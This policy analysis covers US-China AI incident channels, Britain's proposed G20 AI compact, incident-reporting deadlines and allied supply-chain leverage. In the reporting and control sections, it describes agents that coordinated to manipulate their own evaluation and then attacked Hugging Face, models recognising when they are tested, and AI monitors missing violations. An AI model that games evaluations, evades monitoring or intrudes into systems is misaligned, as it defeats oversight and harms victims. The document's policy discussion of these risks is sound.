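The nuclear comparison is also weak because governments owned and closely monitored their weapons, whereas private companies run most frontier models and may find out what an agent did weeks later. Cyberattacks are a closer parallel. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny responsibility.

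A hotline also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon requested a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Lower-ranking technical staff might find it easier to keep talking during a political dispute, if their governments let them.

### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government wants to reduce the risk of an accident without giving up its lead. Bessent argues that the lead itself improves safety, because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. The government also believes China is taking American technology. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

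Trump's statements about AI risk have varied. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. At the Washington summit that month he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He has become more willing to talk about risk, but he has not said he would give up any of the American lead to reduce it.

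Export controls, which China never agreed to, are the strongest limit the United States now places on Chinese AI. They restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new steps also cover chips in overseas data centres, where a Chinese company could rent computing power without importing anything.

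These controls make an agreed limit harder to negotiate. If both countries stopped at today's level and the controls stayed, Beijing would be accepting second place and a permanent shortage of chips. If Washington lifted the controls first, it would give up its advantage before it could check that China was complying. Warnings about incidents avoid this problem because neither side has to slow down to send one. Bessent made a similar point about the military pledge, saying it had "nothing to do with competition".

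China wants to catch up. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". But their best open-weight models are only months behind the leading American models.

Beijing also wants the main negotiations to take place at the UN. In September a foreign journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the incident channel reflected the narrower American focus on security and warnings more than China's preference for broad multilateral rules. Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, did not say whether China had changed its position, but replied that the UN should be the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States as part of building a stable relationship, Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ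 中国外交部* (2026).

An essay published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is some evidence that Xi's calls for human control reflect real concern, although China is behind and so also has an interest in persuading the United States to slow down. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong. Qiushi is written largely for Chinese officials, so the message was probably not meant only for Washington. But the essay does not commit China to any limit, and a government that fears losing control of AI may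 still want to build it first.

### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could ask Bessent who staffs the channel and what counts as an incident. A law that Congress amended in 2022 also lets each house's foreign affairs committee request the text of some non-binding agreements, but not military or intelligence ones.

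Congress could help the channel most by requiring companies to report serious incidents to the federal government within hours. In the port example, the outcome depends more on fast reporting than on anything diplomats do. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours would be a long time for the analysts at the port to wait.

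A federal law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Lawmakers might attach it to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block, although Trump vetoed the one passed in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

Congress could also write the chip controls into law, which would make it harder for a president to trade them away. Some members of both parties support this. In 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, although the final defence bill left it out. A more assertive Congress might therefore improve domestic safety rules but leave American negotiators with less to offer Beijing.

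Congress could not itself negotiate with China, or make a president send or answer a warning. The Senate cannot approve a treaty that the president has not submitted, and even a submitted treaty would need 67 votes.

### Does the channel count as progress?

A few days before the Washington summit, fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, predicted that little would come of it. In Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety*, Kevin Allison correctly forecast "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks" at best. He doubted that the two governments would sign a substantive agreement because, in his view, they define risk differently and Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. James Lewis thought that China had delivered on hardly any of its earlier commitments, and would presumably want to see it keep those first.

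Elly Rostoum pointed to the hacking deal that the two countries made during Xi's state visit in 2015, which she considers "pretty much gone now". The deal was narrower than she suggests, since it banned the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain but not ordinary spying. But its history is worse for the optimists than she makes it sound, because it came with a regular dialogue and a hotline, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

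Emily Otto is more optimistic than some of CEPA's other contributors. She thinks the two countries share an interest in control, because either would rush to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction. She believes progress could begin before China signs anything, and wants the United States to go first by forbidding its companies to automate their research completely and by keeping the networks used to train and test advanced AI off the internet.

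Dylan Welch of the German Marshall Fund also had low expectations, and conceded that recent talks with China had "yielded little other than frustration". Unlike the sceptics, he would count working contacts as progress, because the two governments will need them when the dangers become harder to ignore, and because they could lead to more serious coordination. Some Chinese experts agree. In CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识 向世界释放哪些信号？* (2026), Da Wei of Tsinghua University called the notification mechanism especially important. In the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders personally.

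The Cold War offers limited support for Welch. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. But both agreements followed a crisis that had badly frightened the leaders involved, and that fear may have led to the treaty even without the hotline.

Welch's view would look stronger if the two governments named the offices responsible, agreed on a definition of an incident and exchanged test messages. A warning about a real accident, sent before the victim asked, would be even better evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

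## Britain's proposal for a G20 compact on AI

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when he hosts them in November 2027. So far the Compact consists of four short principles, which his office calls guardrails, and a promise of technical standards to go with them. Its effect will depend largely on how exact those standards are and whether the United States accepts them.

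### From New York to the Liaison Committee

Burnham announced the idea in September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Britain an "honest broker", citing AISI's expertise and the country's relationships with the EU, the United States and China. He was about to meet Donald Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach.

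In his speech to the Assembly, Burnham promised to work towards common global principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they needed, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). The promise was modest, since principles and standards need not limit anything. He returned to the subject on 16 November at the Lord Mayor's Banquet, an annual dinner in the City of London where prime ministers usually talk about foreign policy.

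By 30 November Burnham sounded more alarmed. He told the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the Commons select committees, that AI was at a "tipping point", Barker reported in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

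The attack and the Compact concern different dangers. If AI did help the attackers, they were probably people misusing existing tools. Burnham's main worry on 30 November was recursive self-improvement, and even a good agreement on that might not have protected the pensions department. But the attack gave him a reason to act that voters could understand. He seems to have come to the subject late. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a POLITICO article, reports that he has admitted he needed persuading to put a separate AI minister in his cabinet.

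### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Burnham based his warning on a letter of 29 November from AISI's directors, which the government published the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months".

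They were more definite about safety research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. So they are much less uncertain about whether the safeguards are good enough than about how fast AI will improve and how much harm would follow.

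Most of the evidence that AI research is speeding up comes from the companies. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, OpenAI says that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete nearly half of research tasks lasting several hours, without human help. Anthropic says that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model that OpenAI has rated "High" for self-improvement.

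These figures are striking but hard to interpret. Hours of agent work measure effort, and an agent can spend six days on something useless. The 26% figure depends on what Anthropic counts as leading a project.

METR, an outside organisation with access to Anthropic's internal data, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI, though with substantial uncertainty, according to a letter to MPs from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026). If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for more than half of the increase, so the pace without AI would be below 1.5. On that simple reading, AI makes Anthropic's progress at least a third faster, which is a large effect, though people still do much of the work.

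Burnham's office presented the letter as a briefing on risks, and Burnham himself made the requests that accompanied it. He asked AI companies to be open about what they know and to work with AISI on new standards, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI is to publish details of those standards before the Miami summit. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

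The letter could have supported a stronger proposal. If nobody knows how to make more capable systems safe, one obvious response is to stop building them until somebody does. Burnham has not suggested this, and Trump would almost certainly have refused.

### Human control

The G20 already has principles on AI, which its members, including the United States under Trump's first administration, endorsed at Osaka in 2019. The principles draw on the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, and for the people responsible for them to be transparent and accountable. The Manchester Compact would add little unless it were more specific.

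Burnham's first guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A signatory would probably have to make its developers log what their AI agents do, watch for misbehaviour and keep the ability to shut the agents down. Inspectors could measure much of this, for example by planting known violations and counting how many a developer's monitors catch, or by holding unannounced drills and timing how long a shutdown takes.

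AISI's letter gives some figures of this kind, and they are discouraging. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50, or one in 2,000. Staff presumably chose the most worrying records. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take one person about nine working years, so a rule that a human must check every alarm is already impractical.

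Any realistic rule would therefore let AI do most of the monitoring, but AI monitors can miss violations. When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the excuses in that reasoning misled it. The Compact would need to specify what failure rate is acceptable, and for which kinds of violation.

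It would also need to define control in AI research. Burnham's slogan is that humans must "always retain control". A government could read this as a ban on research that runs without people, or as a requirement that someone approve the finished model. Under the second reading, a company would comply even if the person who approved the model could no longer follow how it had been made. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which is closer to a real limit, but Burnham's guardrail does not include one.

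### Disclosure and incident reporting

Under the second guardrail, governments and the public would learn about the risks, and developers would share what they know and report incidents quickly. Within days, MPs had difficulty getting such information from Anthropic. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, wrote to the company about the passages it had removed from METR's report. White replied on 4 December that Anthropic would not give the committee the full version because it contained commercially sensitive information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

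This argument is convenient for a company, but it may also be right. A report explaining how Anthropic doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same, which would bring the danger closer. One solution would be to publish a summary and give the full version to a government body such as AISI. That might satisfy MPs, but 20 governments would find it harder to agree on, because no American company would willingly send such a document to Beijing.

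Incident reports reveal less about how a model works, and several governments already have rules that a common standard could build on. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from January New York will give large frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they follow the EU's AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, applies to the organisations that attackers might target.

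| Rule | Who reports | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
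| Britain, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | 24 hours for a serious attack |

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is a fifth as long as California's 15 days, but how much stricter it is depends on when each period starts. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she described its 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

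Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network on 1 March, and the company first sees evidence of it on 6 March. If that counts as discovery, California's deadline is 21 March. If the company determines on 9 March that the incident was reportable, New York's deadline is 12 March. But if it takes until 20 March to decide, New York's deadline becomes 23 March, two days after California's. A common rule should probably count from when a company has good reason to suspect an incident, because otherwise companies that investigate slowly will get more time to report.

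A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor. So victims need to report incidents as well as developers, and somebody has to be able to match the two reports. The British bill would help with victim reporting, but it doesn't yet cover government departments, and ministers have promised only to review whether it should.

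The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under California's law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. In that case, it would have made no difference whether the deadline was 15 days or 72 hours.

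The Compact could require companies to report any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage, so that regulators could learn from these cases as aviation regulators learn from near misses. Companies would then file more reports, many of them trivial, but a two-stage rule would keep the work manageable. Within 24 hours, the company would report which systems the model had reached and whether it had stopped. It would send a full account later. The British bill, as ministers introduced it, has a similar rule, requiring a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72.

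A G20 rule would also have to specify which government receives the report. The two American laws require the developers they cover to report to their state, but not to the country where the victim is. Australia waited about three months to hear about the breach of its Medicare statistics service. The G20's most useful addition might be to require the developer's government to pass the first notice to the victim's government within a day.

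Companies may also have too little incentive to report incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Suppose an executive expects news of an incident to cost the company $50 million in lost business. By the formula for compliance given earlier, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50/51, or about 98%, for the fine alone to deter concealment. The embarrassment of exposure adds to the penalty, and some companies have disclosed incidents voluntarily. But G20 members with the same deadline could still get very different results if only some of them set serious fines. They could also misread the results, because a country with few reports may have safe developers or developers that fail to notice incidents.

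### Independent checks and public benefit

The third guardrail is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. A signatory would have to ensure that outsiders could test a company's models and see enough of its records to judge its precautions. Governments could measure this access quite easily, for example by how many days testers had before a model's release, or by whether they could test models used only inside the company. Access to internal models matters because, according to ai-monitor's account of the letter, companies use their most capable models for months to develop the next generation before any government tester sees them.

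The Compact does not yet specify who counts as independent, who pays the experts or what happens when they find a problem. A company could let AISI test its model, receive a bad result and release the model anyway without violating the guardrail as Burnham has worded it.

A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it was a few years ago. In AISI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85% of runs that it was being tested, although the testers had tried to disguise this. A model that can tell a test from real work could behave well only in the test, though this doesn't mean that it does. Tests of what a model can do when it tries are less vulnerable to this problem than tests of how it behaves when nobody is watching.

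Anthropic's dealings with METR are probably the best available example of an independent check, but they fall far short of what rival states would need. The company voluntarily gave an outside organisation access to confidential data and broadly accepted its uncomfortable conclusions. It then removed passages from the published report, and White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". British MPs may be content to trust METR, but it is hard to imagine the Chinese government doing so, or an American company admitting an inspector chosen by Beijing.

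The fourth guardrail combines two aims, which are to use AI for science and medicine and to keep it out of the hands of bad actors. Almost any government could claim to meet the first aim by funding medical research. That aim is probably the easiest part of the Compact to agree on, because China wants to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries and the United States wants to promote American products.

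The guardrail on keeping AI from bad actors is a real restriction, and compliance with it is partly measurable. Testers can time how long they take to get round a model's safeguards, and auditors can check how well a company protects its model weights. But the guardrail does not address open-weight models. Covering them would require China to restrict the kind of AI in which its companies lead, while exempting them would let people who wanted to misuse AI switch to a model a few months behind the frontier. Burnham's office also wants the public to "be confident" that AI is a force for good, which a regulator could not enforce, although an opinion poll could measure it.

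### How the G20 decides

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no formal voting rules. Each leader appoints an envoy, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas meet through the year to negotiate the declaration that leaders issue at the summit. They work by consensus, so a determined member can usually get a sentence weakened or removed. The declaration is only a political commitment, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

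The country that chairs the G20 sets the agenda, writes the first drafts and decides which guests to invite. Trump went further in November 2025, when he said he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to Miami. Burnham can put AI first on the agenda in 2027, but he cannot make the other members agree.

British officials seem to understand this. They told POLITICO in early December that they want agreement on technical standards first and a formal deal later, and they regard American consent as the key to both. This order makes sense because engineers from rival countries can agree on the format of an incident report without their leaders conceding anything, and a standard could be useful even if the summit failed. It also fits the statement adopted at Chapel Hill, in which G20 ministers encouraged the measurement of AI while defending each country's right to govern it. The plan's weakness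 is that agreeing on how to measure something doesn't set a limit on it.

If Britain went ahead without the United States, an AI text would leave out the leading developers. The G20 has got round American objections before. At Hamburg in 2017 the leaders noted the American decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and the other members declared the agreement irreversible. In Johannesburg in 2025 the United States boycotted the summit, and the rest adopted a declaration over its protests. That was worth doing for the climate because the other members produced most of the world's emissions and could still cut them.

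Time is the other difficulty, because the leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026 and then not until Manchester, about eleven months later. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI went from under 1% to 26% in less time than that. Burnham admitted to the Liaison Committee that the world could not wait for the November summit before acting, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he thought governments might have to start putting safeguards in place earlier.

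He could speed things up, because the chair can call an extra summit. Saudi Arabia did so by video in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and Italy did in October 2021 over Afghanistan. An emergency meeting in spring 2027 could adopt a simple reporting rule and leave the harder questions for Manchester. But those earlier meetings followed events that every member already regarded as a crisis.

### The comparison with 2009

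Burnham hopes to follow the example of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20. In April 2009, during the worst banking crisis since the 1930s, Brown hosted the group's leaders in London. They promised $1.1 trillion, mostly through the International Monetary Fund and other lenders, and agreed to regulate every financial institution whose failure could endanger the whole system. They also created the Financial Stability Board.

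The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, wrote stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national authorities applied them, all without a treaty. This is the best evidence for Burnham's approach because it shows that a non-binding G20 text, supported by technical standards, can change how powerful companies behave.

Carsten Jung objects that many countries had systemically important banks in 2009. The Financial Stability Board's first list of such banks, published in 2011, supports him. It named 29 banks with headquarters in 12 countries. Eight were American, four British and four French, and the rest were from other European countries, Japan and China. Most of the important governments had such a bank, so Brown could offer to restrain British banks if others restrained theirs. A similar list of frontier AI developers would contain American companies, some Chinese ones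 and few others, and Burnham has no British frontier developer that he could offer to restrain in return.

The G20 may still be able to achieve something despite this objection. Countries without a frontier developer can still suffer a cyberattack or an engineered virus, so they have a reason to want rules, and together they are a large market. But they would be asking others to accept a burden that they would hardly share themselves, which is a harder request than Brown's.

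Brown had other advantages. The crisis had already happened, so he did not have to persuade anyone that it was possible. The United States wanted action, and President Bush had convened the first G20 leaders' summit in November 2008. The Basel Committee had existed since 1974, and its members had legal powers over banks, whereas AISI relies largely on companies' permission to test their models.

Even with those advantages, the Basel Committee took until December 2010, 20 months after the London summit, to publish the new capital rules, and it gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. If the G20 agreed in Miami to write AI standards and kept to the same pace, it would publish them in August 2028.

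### International principles before a British law

Burnham could also act at home. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to a system's risk, stronger independent oversight and more transparency. In its reply of 20 November the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter. Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee that common international principles should come before a dedicated bill, and gave no timetable for one.

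There is a reasonable case for waiting. AI companies already face different rules in California, New York and the EU, and hurried British rules might conflict with whatever the G20 agrees. Britain is also a fairly small market. If its rules were much stricter than other countries', a company might delay releasing a model there, and AISI might lose some of the goodwill its access depends on. A bill could also irritate Trump in the year Burnham most needs his consent.

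The case for legislating first is stronger, at least for the second and third guardrails. Britain is asking other governments to make developers report incidents and accept independent checks, but no British law makes frontier developers do either. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill lets ministers add requirements, but Burnham accepts that it does not fully deal with AI. A short act could give AISI the right to test frontier models offered in Britain and to see documents such as the full METR report in confidence. British negotiators would then have a working example to show the sherpas, and could find out which parts of the standards companies can meet before asking the whole G20 to adopt them.

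Brown acted at home before the G20 leaders met in London. His government rescued Britain's largest failing banks in October 2008, and seven weeks before the summit Parliament passed a Banking Act with new powers to deal with banks in trouble.

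## What Britain and its allies could agree without Washington or Beijing

Burnham needs American consent for a G20 text, but Britain and its allies already test AI models together without it. Some of them also make machines and components that no frontier developer can easily replace, so they could try to agree limits among themselves and refuse to supply anyone who broke them. This would be difficult because the countries with the most control over the supply chain also depend heavily on American protection.

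### The network of testing institutes

The main forum for joint testing is a network of ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name omits "safety", which may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

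Its first joint test was modest. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, each team recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so that the teams could discuss how these affected the results.

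Any limit based on a measured capability depends on countries measuring it the same way. Suppose an agreement banned the release of models that score above 50% on a weapons test. If the British institute scored a model at 48% and the Japanese institute scored it at 53%, the agreement would allow its release in Britain but ban it in Japan.

The second exercise, described in the network's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The testers found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. The third, described in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, though the institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores. Nine of the ten members, all except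 the United States, took part in each of these exercises.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first voluntary guidance for outside testers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the topics the guidance covers, including how to make results comparable and how to get the best performance out of a model. The Canadian institute has separately argued that testers should publish as much as possible but withhold sensitive material on cyberattack and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That is sensible, but it means governments will find it hardest to share the tests that matter most for a limit on dangerous capabilities.

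### Borrowed access

AISI can test an open-weight model as soon as anyone can download it. It needs a company's permission to test a closed model before release, to switch off that model's safeguards, or to examine a model that the company uses only internally. The events of 2026 showed that the White House can also interfere.

In early June, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access, as Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study. The 12 June order covered even foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The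 Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic had not done this before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later in September it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a senior official gave the reason as "because they're American companies".

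Britain lobbied against the request, and by 12 October Washington had dropped it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but also said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The reversal shows that an ally can change American policy by asking. It is weaker evidence that an ally has leverage, because Britain does not seem to have threatened anything and American companies benefit when AISI finds faults in their models.

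This limits Burnham's offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI can lend them staff and methods, and its testing software, Inspect, is free to download, but it cannot give them access to an unreleased American model. A Canadian or German minister would usually have to accept AISI's account of what such a model could do, unless the company also let their country's testers examine it.

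Britain already has agreements to work with several governments, including one signed with the United States in April 2024 and the renewed partnership with Canada. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, but that this should not be seen as weakening its relationship with Washington (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The Budget has since added £500 million for model testing and cyber defence. More money would let AISI test more models but would not give it a right of access to them.

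### Who could withhold what

The supply chain gives some allies a stronger position than Britain's. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes the most advanced ones mainly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns on them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Those machines need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and about half of the silicon wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

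| What allies could withhold | Main holders | How soon American developers would feel it | Who would pay first | How Washington could retaliate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and materials | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | A year or more for new machines, sooner for materials and repairs | The suppliers, then chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea | Tariffs; withholding American parts |
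| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks or months | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung | Reduced military support |
| Access to the European market | EU | Months | European businesses that use the models | Tariffs; cutting off models |
| Sites and power for data centres | Canada, Norway, France and others | Years for new sites, at once for existing ones | Places that lose the investment | Building elsewhere |
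| Researchers | Britain, Canada, France and others | Years | Taxpayers who fund rival jobs | Higher pay and easier visas |
| Intelligence | Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | At once | Both sides | Withholding its own intelligence |

ASML's monopoly is the most famous of these, but refusing to sell machines would work slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already have. Suppose their stock of chips doubles every year, and better algorithms triple what each chip can do. Their effective computing power would then grow sixfold a year. Without any new chips, it would still triple in a year, which would otherwise have taken about seven months. A complete year-long embargo would therefore set them back by less than five months. The delay would be longer if research on algorithms also needed the missing chips.

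The Dutch government would also be acting against ASML, its country's most valuable company, and Washington could retaliate by restricting exports of the same machines. ASML's subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light sources, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that contain American technology.

Taiwan and South Korea could do more damage faster, but they are the least likely to try. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona, which will gradually weaken Taiwan's position. Many of the suppliers have already joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

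The allies have less left to withhold from China, because the Netherlands and Japan already restrict sales of advanced chipmaking equipment there, partly under American pressure. Beijing can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. In November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

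### The EU AI Act

Europe's strongest legal tool is the AI Act. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

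The withdrawal order is a bigger threat than the fine. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU. The largest fine would be $3 billion, but leaving the EU would cost it $20 billion in annual sales. So the company should be willing to spend a good deal on meeting European rules, as long as it believes the Commission would issue the order. But European businesses would lose the model too, and they would complain to the Commission.

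Washington would probably treat an order of this kind as an attack on American industry. When the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to new tariffs. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from the United States because of his role in regulating social media. The June order on Mythos showed that Washington can also remove the models itself, which would leave Europe with no models to withdraw.

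The Act has much the same gap on dangerous capabilities as the Council of Europe's convention, because it largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market. It would not cover a model that an American company used only internally.

### Electricity, people and secrets

Americans increasingly object to data centres, which has made sites for them more valuable. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to García Herrero (2026) in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. An ally with spare electricity could offer a site on condition that it may inspect what runs there. But AI companies can choose between many hosts, including Gulf states that may demand less scrutiny.

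Some Europeans want to trade energy and permits for access to American models. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that this treats access as worth almost any concession. Forethought, a research organisation, supports bargaining for access but advises middle powers to build factories, robots and batteries as well, because powerful AI will need physical industry. It does not recommend developing their own frontier models, since catching up with the United States seems very hard.

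Researchers are weak leverage because a government cannot order them home. Britain could gain useful expertise by paying people to leave American laboratories for AISI, but the laboratories could pay more.

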